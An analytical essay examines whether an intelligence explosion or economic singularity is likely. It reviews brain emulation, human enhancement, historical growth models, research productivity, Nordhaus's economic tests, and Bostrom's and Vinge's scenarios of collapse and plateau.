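Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, have long hoped to reach superhuman intelligence without first inventing AI. Their most ambitious proposal is whole brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the author well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

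Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring (a connectome), recordings of its neurons' activity, and a computer model that fits both. Researchers have made much more progress with small brains than with large ones.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | all, in about ten animals | about half | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
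| Fruit fly | about 166,000, including the nerve cord | all, in both sexes | tens of thousands | whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming circuits |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain scanned, checking unfinished | about 80% | particular circuits, such as eye movement |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million | patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 0.00007% of the brain | hundreds | full-size networks with estimated wiring |

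The largest complete map of neural connections is of the male fruit fly's nervous system, which Google and the Janelia Research Campus published in September 2026 after a decade of work. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) count 125 million connections in the map and say a model of the human brain remains out of reach.

Six months earlier, the company Eon Systems had claimed to have gone beyond mapping. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), its chief executive, Michael Andregg, reported that a simple model of neurons, wired according to a fly's connectome, could control a simulated body with 91 per cent "behavior accuracy". Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains why the fly was not an emulation. The programmers of the simulated body had already built in walking and grooming, and the brain model only switched these routines on and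 off. Even a random signal could have produced fly-like behavior. The foundation campaigns for brain emulation, which makes its criticism more convincing. A real test would compare neural activity in the model with neural activity in a living fly.

Mapping is the most visible obstacle to emulating a human brain. In the largest human sample, about one cubic millimetre, software identified some 16,000 cells. Experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct the mapping of each neuron, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take one person about 150 million years of full-time work. Before compression, the images alone would fill more than two zettabytes (two trillion gigabytes).

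AI is reducing the labour of mapping brains. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust that taking the images for a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and human checking another $7–21 billion. Better software can reduce the checking, which made up more than 95 per cent of the total. The full cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for zebrafish. A human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, but $86 billion at the $1 that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects for about 2030. A large government could afford the lower figure, provided that human neurons, which are bigger and more tangled, cost no more to map than a fish's.

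Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring would not be enough to emulate it. Biologists published the roundworm's wiring in 1986, yet forty years later models of its 300 or so neurons reproduce only basic behaviours. A map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each responds or how chemical signals change its behaviour. Researchers can learn this by recording from a living animal. But in a mouse, light scatters so much that microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres, and in people, surgeons can record from a few hundred neurons at best. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to study small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, then apply those rules to larger brains, but nobody has yet shown that this works. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* reports on a review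 that also considers the accuracy of emulations to be limited by measurement of the living brain, as well as by computing power.

Computing power is the easier part. The online summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. This speed is 10,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate, because matching the brain's results may take less computation than copying its machinery. The El Capitan supercomputer already has 5.4 petabytes of memory, and Colossus exceeds the required speed on paper. A Chinese team led by Lu has run a network of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at least 65 times slower than real time. The team estimated the network's wiring from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, so it was not a copy of any particular person's brain.

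The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so more funding could speed it up. But much of the recent progress came from AI that traces neurons, and AI systems already do research that no emulation is close to doing. Emulation now looks more like a possible result of advanced AI than a route to it. Emulated scientists might still contribute to an intelligence explosion, since engineers could copy them and run them on faster hardware.

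### Implants, genes, drugs and longer lives

Brain implants have made progress as medical devices. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people with paralysis have used Neuralink's 1,024-electrode implant to control a cursor at up to 8 bits a second. Ordinary speech conveys about 39 bits a second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. The two measures aren't strictly equivalent, but an implant evidently doesn't let a healthy person express ideas faster than speech does. No one has shown that a faster connection would produce better ideas, either.

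Drugs have small effects on healthy people's cognition. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Carl Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. If those gains carried over to IQ, which is doubtful, they would amount to about 3 points for methylphenidate and 2 for modafinil.

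Genetic selection might achieve more, but it would be slow. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that parents who chose the embryo with the best genetic score for cognitive ability could expect a gain of about 2.5 IQ points over an average embryo. Better genetic predictors would raise that figure. But a child selected as an embryo in 2026 will not be doing research until about 2050, and a second round of selection would take another generation. Even if each round added 10 points, a society would need a century to gain 40 points, while AI companies release new models several times a year.

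The economist Robin Hanson argues that the easy ways of raising human intelligence will come first and that further gains will get harder. The argument is strongest for drugs, because evolution would probably have already found any small chemical change that made the brain much better without drawbacks. It is weaker for genes, because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, and parents could combine far more of the helpful ones than any living person has. The main obstacle to genetic enhancement is the length of a human generation. Chalmers adds that any enhancement built around a biological brain is limited by the slowness of neurons and perhaps by the brain's design. He expects such enhancement to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, with machines taking over later.

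Life extension has produced larger effects, but in mice. Richard Miller and colleagues reported in 2014 that a high dose of the drug rapamycin lengthened median lifespan by 23 per cent in males and 26 per cent in females. A trial that measured the same thing in healthy people would take decades, and many interventions that work in mice fail in humans. If the result did carry over, and scientists worked for 50 years instead of 40, the number of experienced researchers would eventually rise by up to a quarter. That would be welcome, but it would be a one-off gain that did not make the next one come sooner.

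## The long record of growth and invention

For most of history, population growth and invention may have reinforced each other in a loop like the one that could drive an intelligence explosion. More people had more ideas, and better ideas fed more people. If this loop existed, growth should have sped up over the centuries. Long series of population and output give some evidence on whether it did, and on what can break such a loop.

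### The population formula that ran out in 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the previous 2,000 years. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster's group argued that humans differ from fruit flies because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the result to their data:

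N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the divisor approaches zero and N goes to infinity. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains. From 1960, with 67 years left, the population would double in 34 years, then in 17, then in 8.

For 2000, the divisor is 26.87^0.99, or about 26, so the formula gives 6.9 billion people. For 2020, the divisor is 6.7, and the formula gives 27 billion.

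| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the real population fell behind it only from about 1993. It was bound to fail soon after that, because it eventually implied growth of 14 per cent a year, which would require about 60 per cent of all women of childbearing age to give birth every year.

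But the population stopped following the curve long before it reached any biological limit. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because families were having more. As child deaths fell, parents chose to have fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities reinforced the change. In UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. The pattern therefore began to break within a few years of the paper's publication. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

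Von Foerster probably didn't expect an infinite population. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* notes that the date he predicted for it was his 115th birthday, and that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years. In the same article, the economist Javier Birchenall finds no fault with the mathematics but thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law.

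The pattern also held for less time than the paper suggested. The formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, while most modern estimates lie between 170 and 300 million. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev dates the start of the good fit to about 1600. The physicist Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was roughly exponential at first, then gradually accelerated, and became hyperbolic only from about 1700. World population therefore followed a hyperbola for perhaps 250 to 350 years. This shows that a feedback loop can speed up growth for centuries, but not that it will keep doing so.

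### Growth models of the whole human past

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the loop in 1993. In his model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until it has used up the extra food. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is nearly what von Foerster's group had found.

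Kremer also had evidence from comparing isolated regions. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more technologically advanced by the time Europeans reconnected them, and the four did rank in order of size. Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in much more than size, but this comparison doesn't depend on guesses about how many people lived in the year 1000.

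Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, turned from population to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. This series kept rising after birth rates fell, because each person was producing more. His basic equation is

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where y is output, s sets the overall pace and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Any B above zero sends output to infinity at a finite date. Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague in one century could delay everything after it, and fitted the model to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. He found a B of 0.55, which means that when the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by 46 per cent. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

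The fitted model also gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes. That figure assumes the model is right, which is the main uncertainty. Without the shocks, output would have had to grow by about 6.5 per cent in 2019 to explode in 2047, but it grew by a little under 3 per cent. Output has therefore already fallen behind its curve, as population did after 1993. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, rather than as a literal forecast of the date. He thinks the economy could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

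In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson instead described the same history as a sequence of exponential growth modes. The economy doubled roughly every 225,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years or less under industry. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 250 at the first transition and at least 60 at the second. If we divide 15 years by these factors, the economy would double every three weeks to three months in the next mode. Hanson's own estimate was in days or weeks. Both estimates extrapolate from only two transitions, which are too few to show whether a third is due.

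### How good the ancient data are

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE, so Kremer and many later economists relied on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Its figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a region's population from their opinion of its economy, so economists who use the figures to show that population and technology rose together may be rediscovering McEvedy and Jones's assumptions.

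Ben Garfinkel raised similar doubts in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, drawing on radiocarbon dating, which suggests that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions rather than a smooth worldwide acceleration. Three exponentials or three S-curves might describe the record as well as one hyperbola does. Garfinkel thought it more likely that premodern growth was irregular and had a low upper limit.

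In the comments under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepted much of this. When he fitted his model only to data before 1700, it gave a probability of about 0.1 to output as high as that of 1820, so the Industrial Revolution looks more like a sudden break than a continuation. He also admitted that the data are so bad that sophisticated statistics may add little to an ordinary argument. But he objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model, although any value above zero leads to infinity. He added that an episodic history doesn't support doubts about a singularity, because Hanson's growth modes also get faster, and once the next one arrives, another could follow within days.

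I think this reply is right about the logic.

Another jump is as possible if past growth came in sudden jumps as it is if growth followed a smooth curve. But a history of sudden jumps provides no date for the next one, and the forecasts that place it in the 2020s to 2040s are based entirely on the smooth curve.

American output per person has grown steadily by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, which fits badly with every accelerating model. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing number of researchers, and faster growth requires a feedback loop in which output produces more people, who then produce more output. Rich societies broke that loop when they began to have fewer children. In *1960*, the blogger Alexander (2019) described this as a singularity that was cancelled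 around 1960, and suggested that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more AI systems without waiting twenty years for new researchers to grow up. The historical record is therefore better evidence of what such a loop can do than of whether AI will restore it.

### Kurzweil's milestones and Modis's S-curve

Kurzweil argues that progress accelerates across all of technology and much of biology, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his account, each generation of tools helps people make the next one more quickly. Any one technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so overall capability keeps rising. In a 2001 essay he estimated that the pace of progress doubles every decade. The ten decades of the twenty-first century would then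 run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the pace of 2000, adding up to about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 pace.

Kurzweil had good measurements for computing. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2012. But for history as a whole, Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the first stone tools, writing, printing and the computer. He plotted the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the milestone happened, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fell near a straight line, with the gaps shrinking towards the present.

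The choice of milestones could produce such a line by itself, because people remember recent events in more detail. If a historian picks about five milestones for each tenfold stretch of time (five between a billion and 100 million years ago, five between 100 million and 10 million, and so on down to the last century), the gaps will shrink steadily towards the present, whatever really happened. A historian using the same habits in 1900 would have drawn a line heading towards 1900. Population estimates have their own problems, but they don't depend on choosing milestones.

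In 2002, Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, assembled 28 milestones of this kind from lists by several scientists and reference works. He found that a logistic curve fitted them as well as an exponential did. If the logistic curve is right, the rate of change peaked near the end of the twentieth century, and major milestones should now start to arrive further apart. His analysis has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, because it depends on someone's choice of milestones. The length of the next gap, for example, depends on whether the list-maker thinks language models are as important as the internet. Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite forecasts from very similar data, which is a good reason to trust neither forecast.

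### Ideas that are harder to find

The main evidence for stagnation is that research productivity has fallen. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined it as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 the density of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Thorstad cites this eighteenfold fall in productivity against Bostrom. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. They also found declines in the productivity of research on crop yields and medicine.

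The decline in research productivity depends on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling in 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and a doubling in 2014 added billions, so each researcher was adding far more transistors than before. Percentages are still the right unit for a question about growth rates, but falling research productivity does not show that a self-improving loop would fade. Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. That makes the returns to research (r) about 5, far above the threshold of 1. AI researchers could therefore in principle have produced an explosion in the same field that provides the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. The true r is probably lower, because chip designers also benefited from expensive new factories and from discoveries in other fields.

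For the wider economy, by contrast, Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply that β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is about 3. If doubling the researchers doubles progress, r is only about a third. AI researchers would still raise growth, perhaps by a lot, because companies could add them much faster than universities train people. But better ideas across the whole economy would not keep the growth rate rising unless the extra output also paid for more machines. Roodman similarly points out that when capital, labour and technology all feed one another, output can accelerate even while the returns to research are falling.

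Scientists also disagree about whether their work has become less original. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. On their index, a paper scores close to 1 if later authors cite it but not the older work it built on, because it has displaced that work, and closer to −1 if they cite both. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010.

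Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of this decline comes from errors in the database. A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because later authors can't cite references that aren't there, and such records are more common among older papers. Park and his colleagues replied that the decline remains after they adjust for this. In their original results, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew sharply. So the average could fall even if science produced as many breakthroughs as before, though producing them would take many more scientists. AI might help with one possible cause, which is how much newcomers have to read before they reach the frontier. It is unknown whether AI would overturn old ideas or mainly extend them.

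### Running out of researchers

If progress depends on the number of researchers, a shrinking population is a more serious problem than ideas becoming harder to find. Most growth models assume that the population grows or stays constant. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones models a population that shrinks at a steady rate, as it eventually would if women everywhere had fewer than two children on average. In his model, knowledge approaches a ceiling, and living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

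The ceiling exists because the total amount of future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. If efficiency is now growing by 1 per cent a year and β is 3, it would never rise more than about 59 per cent above its present level. If the number of researchers stayed constant, efficiency would rise without limit, though more and more slowly.

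AI removes the assumption that researchers must be human. Even a fixed number of AI researchers that never improved would eliminate Jones's ceiling, as long as somebody maintained the machines, and this requires far less than an intelligence explosion. The UN projects that the world's population won't start to fall until the 2080s, so population decline could cause a plateau, in which technology levels off, only if AI research had stalled for decades beforehand.

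### Nordhaus's tests and the economy in 2026

By late 2026 the American economy was growing quickly, but not unusually so. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, according to a revised government estimate reported by Axios in November. It had also grown by more than 4 per cent in every year from 1997 to 2000. Business investment in AI accounted for part of the 2026 figure, so some of the growth came from building data centres rather than from what they produce. Output per hour rose 2.1 per cent from a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which was at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. By Kurzweil's rule, progress in 2026 should be about six times as fast as in 2000, when productivity was growing by around 3 per cent a year.

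Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, proposed more careful tests. He defined an economic singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year, which would double the economy in less than four years. He argued mainly that cheap computing leads there only if people and companies can easily replace other goods and inputs with information, so that spending shifts towards whatever improves fastest. Otherwise, the parts of the economy that improve slowly hold growth back. In a simulation that Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model*, when machines can replace workers fairly easily, growth accelerates even though the quality of capital improves by a constant 10 per cent a year.

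Nordhaus checked seven of the model's predictions about ordinary statistics for the United States and found that five failed and two passed. In a revised version, Nordhaus (2021) again concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates some of the tests every month and adds others.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
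|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | Yes, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | No | Not tracked |
| Capital rises quickly relative to output | No | Left out, because the direction is unclear |
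| Wages grow faster | No | Not tracked |
| Spending shifts to fast-improving industries | No | Not tracked |

In July, six of Stanford's 12 indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". It compares each series with what would have happened if its trend had gone flat after 2010, so a series can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise as it did before. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, kept rising this way and show no acceleration.

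Capital's share of income is still a useful indicator because it rises in almost every model in which machines replace workers. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share would reach that level around 2100 if it kept rising at its pace since 2000, almost half a percentage point a year. But most of the rise since 2000 came before modern AI. Haver Analytics found that labour's share of business income fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022, and found no further fall by early 2026 that could be attributed to AI.

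Rapid automation would be easy to distinguish from this slow drift. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 per cent and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Labour's share would fall about eight times as fast as on Nordhaus's trend, but growth would still be below his threshold for a singularity.

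### Institutions and the pace of change

Organisations may change more slowly than technology, which would explain the missing acceleration. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because regulators require them and some harms appear only with time.

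They don't treat this limit as fixed. They want researchers to ask how much testing computer simulation could replace, and how regulators could work faster. A delay for each drug also doesn't limit how many drugs can be developed at once. If AI supplied ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could run ten times as many trials, patients would wait just as long for the first new drug, but would then receive ten times as many a year. Running that many trials would take more doctors, volunteers and regulators, so progress would still depend on institutions.

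Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to doing research alone. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This fairly tests whether AI can replace a scientist, but not how much it speeds up scientists who choose the questions and correct the mistakes. METR found that most of the gain at Anthropic came from helping scientists in this way.

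Their argument is much stronger for hospitals, courts and schools than for AI companies. An AI laboratory can adopt a new model the day training finishes and let it write code without anyone's permission. Slow institutions could therefore hold back a singularity in the loose sense without doing much to delay an intelligence explosion. They would substantially delay the explosion only if the laboratories needed new power stations, factories or public consent to continue.

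People who expect an explosion reply that output statistics lag behind capability. Factories began to buy electric motors in the 1880s, but American productivity surged only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. Computers showed a similar delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity picked up about eight years later.

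Some of AI's benefits may never appear in economic statistics. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in them. For example, a free chatbot that gives good medical advice adds almost nothing to measured output, and may reduce it if people pay for fewer appointments.

Google's chief economist made an earlier version of this objection about digital services, and Nordhaus answered it. Businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology in 2002, and when technology helps an airline fill its planes, the gain is counted in the airline's output. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 per cent of the economy. If statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate national growth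 by 0.25 points. (The working paper gives 0.025, which appears to be a slip.) Unmeasured benefits are also not new, since earlier statisticians missed most of the value of antibiotics, anaesthetics and indoor plumbing. AI may be harder to measure than smartphones were, but if the economy grew by 20 per cent and the official figures showed 4 per cent, they would be missing four fifths of the growth.

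Mismeasurement is therefore a weak explanation for disappointing productivity figures, and delayed adoption is a better one. But delay could explain any disappointing figure unless we limit how long it can last. Electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories, and companies have adopted AI much faster than that. So if machines can do most cognitive work by 2035 and productivity is still growing by 2 per cent a year in 2050, slow adoption will be a poor explanation.

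Investment responds sooner than output, because companies have to build before they can sell. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter used investment to infer what the largest technology firms expect. The five biggest American ones spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate that a boom would have to raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold to justify this spending. The firms are making a very large bet on one sector, but a gain of that size would fall well short of a singularity. Investors have also been wrong before about how soon a new technology would pay, as were many of those who financed Britain's railways in the 1840s.

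## Stagnation, collapse and extinction as alternative futures

If growth never accelerates into a singularity, civilization could follow several different paths. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts possible futures into four families. In extinction, humans die out and nothing continues their civilization. In recurrent collapse, civilization falls, recovers and falls again without end. In a plateau, technology levels off for good. In posthumanity, technology or wealth radically changes the human condition, for example by greatly lengthening lives or adding huge numbers of emulated minds.

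Humanity could become posthuman without a singularity. Bostrom describes both a gradual and a sudden path to posthumanity, and uses the term "singularity hypothesis" only for the sudden one. Ruling out his other three families of scenarios (extinction, recurrent collapse and plateau) would therefore not show that a singularity will happen.

### Whether collapse could repeat for ever

Bostrom thinks an endless cycle of collapse would need a finely balanced cause. The cause would have to strike every advanced civilization, because otherwise a luckier one would eventually escape the cycle. No civilization could learn to prevent it, yet it could never be bad enough to kill everyone. He calls this a homeostatic mechanism, one that keeps a quantity within a narrow range, as a thermostat does.

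Such a cause is easier to imagine than Bostrom suggests. Suppose that biotechnology eventually lets thousands of people make a lethal virus at home. When civilization reaches this level, someone releases a virus, and the survivors lose their laboratories. The danger then disappears until their descendants rebuild the technology. This mechanism needs no careful tuning, because each collapse removes the technology that caused it. Bostrom's other conditions are harder to meet. Some people would have to survive every collapse without anyone ever finding a lasting defence, which would be remarkable over a hundred cycles.

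Even if the cycle eventually ended, two or three collapses, each followed by a thousand years of recovery, would delay a singularity far beyond any date its advocates predict.

### Whether technology could level off

Bostrom considers two kinds of plateau. In the first, technology stays at about today's level. He finds this implausible because change is now exceptionally rapid and several long trends would have to end. He wrote that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, it would be seven times as large by 2050 and almost 50 times as large by 2100.

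The economic trend has weakened since then. World output has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year since 2007, and at that rate it would reach only about 3.6 times its 2007 level by 2050 and 16 times by 2100, though that is still far from stagnation. Rapid technological change is also weaker evidence against future stagnation than it seems, because a logistic curve rises fastest halfway to its ceiling. Rapid progress today makes it unlikely that technology has just peaked, but progress would also be rapid if technology were about to gain as much again as it has so far and then stop.

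A plateau well above today's level but short of posthumanity is therefore more plausible. Bostrom doubts that physical limits would cause one, since known physical laws seem to permit posthuman technology. He also does not think people would choose one, because their refusal to go further would have to be worldwide and permanent.

The remaining explanation is that posthuman technology is too hard to develop. Bostrom argues that if people could divide the work into feasible steps, the difficulty would delay the technology but not prevent it. A permanent halt would require every route to depend on some enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody can build or test in parts. Molecular manufacturing, which would assemble objects atom by atom, might be like that, but AI is not, since engineers have improved it by trial and error for decades.

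This argument assumes that researchers never run out. In Charles Jones's Empty Planet model they do, but AI could replace them, so progress would plateau for this reason only if AI failed to do so. Bostrom also sets timescales aside when he asks sceptics whether they really think a technology won't arrive even in 10,000 years. If posthuman technology takes that long, there will have been no singularity.

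### Why the middle two might not last

Bostrom expects recurrent collapse and plateaus to give way eventually to extinction or posthumanity. A civilization that keeps collapsing and recovering, or that stays on a plateau, remains within a narrow range of technology. If every cycle or century brings some chance of leaving that range, the chance of remaining within it falls over time. For example, if each cycle of collapse and recovery lasts 1,000 years and has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction or posthumanity, the chance that the pattern survives 20 cycles, or 20,000 years, is 0.9²⁰, about 12 per cent.

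If the chance of escape is only 1 per cent per cycle, however, the pattern has an even chance of lasting 69,000 years. The argument is therefore little guide to the next few millennia. It also fails, as Bostrom notes, if the chance of escape shrinks quickly enough. If that chance starts at 10 per cent and halves with each cycle, the pattern has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

Such shrinkage is easier to imagine for a plateau, which is why Bostrom thinks plateaus could last longer than cycles. A government with enough surveillance might get better at suppressing change with each century. Vinge (2005) described a similar future of "ubiquitous law enforcement", made possible by spectacular and malignant improvements in software.

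Bostrom accepts that even a posthuman civilization could fall back to the human condition, and any constant risk of extinction, however small, would eventually destroy it. It could last indefinitely only if the risk kept falling. He thinks superintelligent planning and settlements on several planets might keep reducing the risk.

### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

In his 2007 talk, Vinge described in more detail how a future without a singularity might begin. He still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he asked what would happen if nobody ever worked out how to write the software. In this scenario, which he called the Age of Failed Dreams, software falls further behind hardware, and buyers lose interest in chips they can't exploit. Chipmakers slow down even though physics would let them continue, and research on new materials then stagnates without better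 computers. Vinge listed symptoms of such a future, most of which we can now check.

| Symptom | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing software remains a job for human engineers | Fading at AI companies, where models write much of the code under supervision |
| Huge software projects fail beyond rescue | Some have. Britain scrapped a national patient-records programme in 2011 after spending billions of pounds |
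| Large automation projects fail spectacularly | Occasionally. Flight-control software contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people |
| Demand for advanced chips falls | No. The world's stock of AI chips is growing rapidly |
| Nobody has software to exploit the largest databases | No. Language models learn from much of the internet |
| Nanotechnology that can assemble almost anything stays out of reach | Yes |

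The failures in the table are real, but they haven't caused the drop in demand for chips that Vinge's sequence depends on. Software has also begun to exploit scientific data. In his 2024 lecture *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord notes that biologists had determined the structures of about 50,000 proteins before DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted 200 million.

One of Vinge's ideas has held up better. In 2005 he proposed, half-jokingly, that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Neil Thompson's results for chess, weather prediction and other tasks fit this well. AI still advanced quickly because computing power grew exponentially, and the logarithm of an exponential rises steadily. If a shortage of electricity or money stopped that growth, AI would plateau under Vinge's rule, even if demand for chips was high.

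Vinge imagined three sequels to the Age of Failed Dreams. In A Return to MADness, environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War policy of deterring an attack by threatening total retaliation. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of Vinge's talk, one "bad afternoon" then sends humanity back to the Stone Age, and the survivors gradually die out. In The Golden Age, the population settles at around 3 billion, and educated, long-lived people make slow, peaceful progress. In The Wheel of Time, civilization repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. Vinge feared the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the Golden Age.

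These outcomes resemble Bostrom's families, but in Vinge's account a plateau might lead to collapse. He thought failed software would make disaster more likely, because the threats of war and environmental damage would remain, with no superintelligence to help deal with them.

Nuclear tension has returned for reasons other than software failure. Ord judges that nuclear risk has risen since he wrote *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a collapse in funding for arms-control work, and the then-approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

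### What past collapses show about recovery

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and infrastructure until the extra complexity uses more resources than it brings in. The geographer Jared Diamond emphasised deforestation, exhausted soil and other environmental damage, which can grow so slowly that nobody reacts. Either process could in principle bring down a global civilization.

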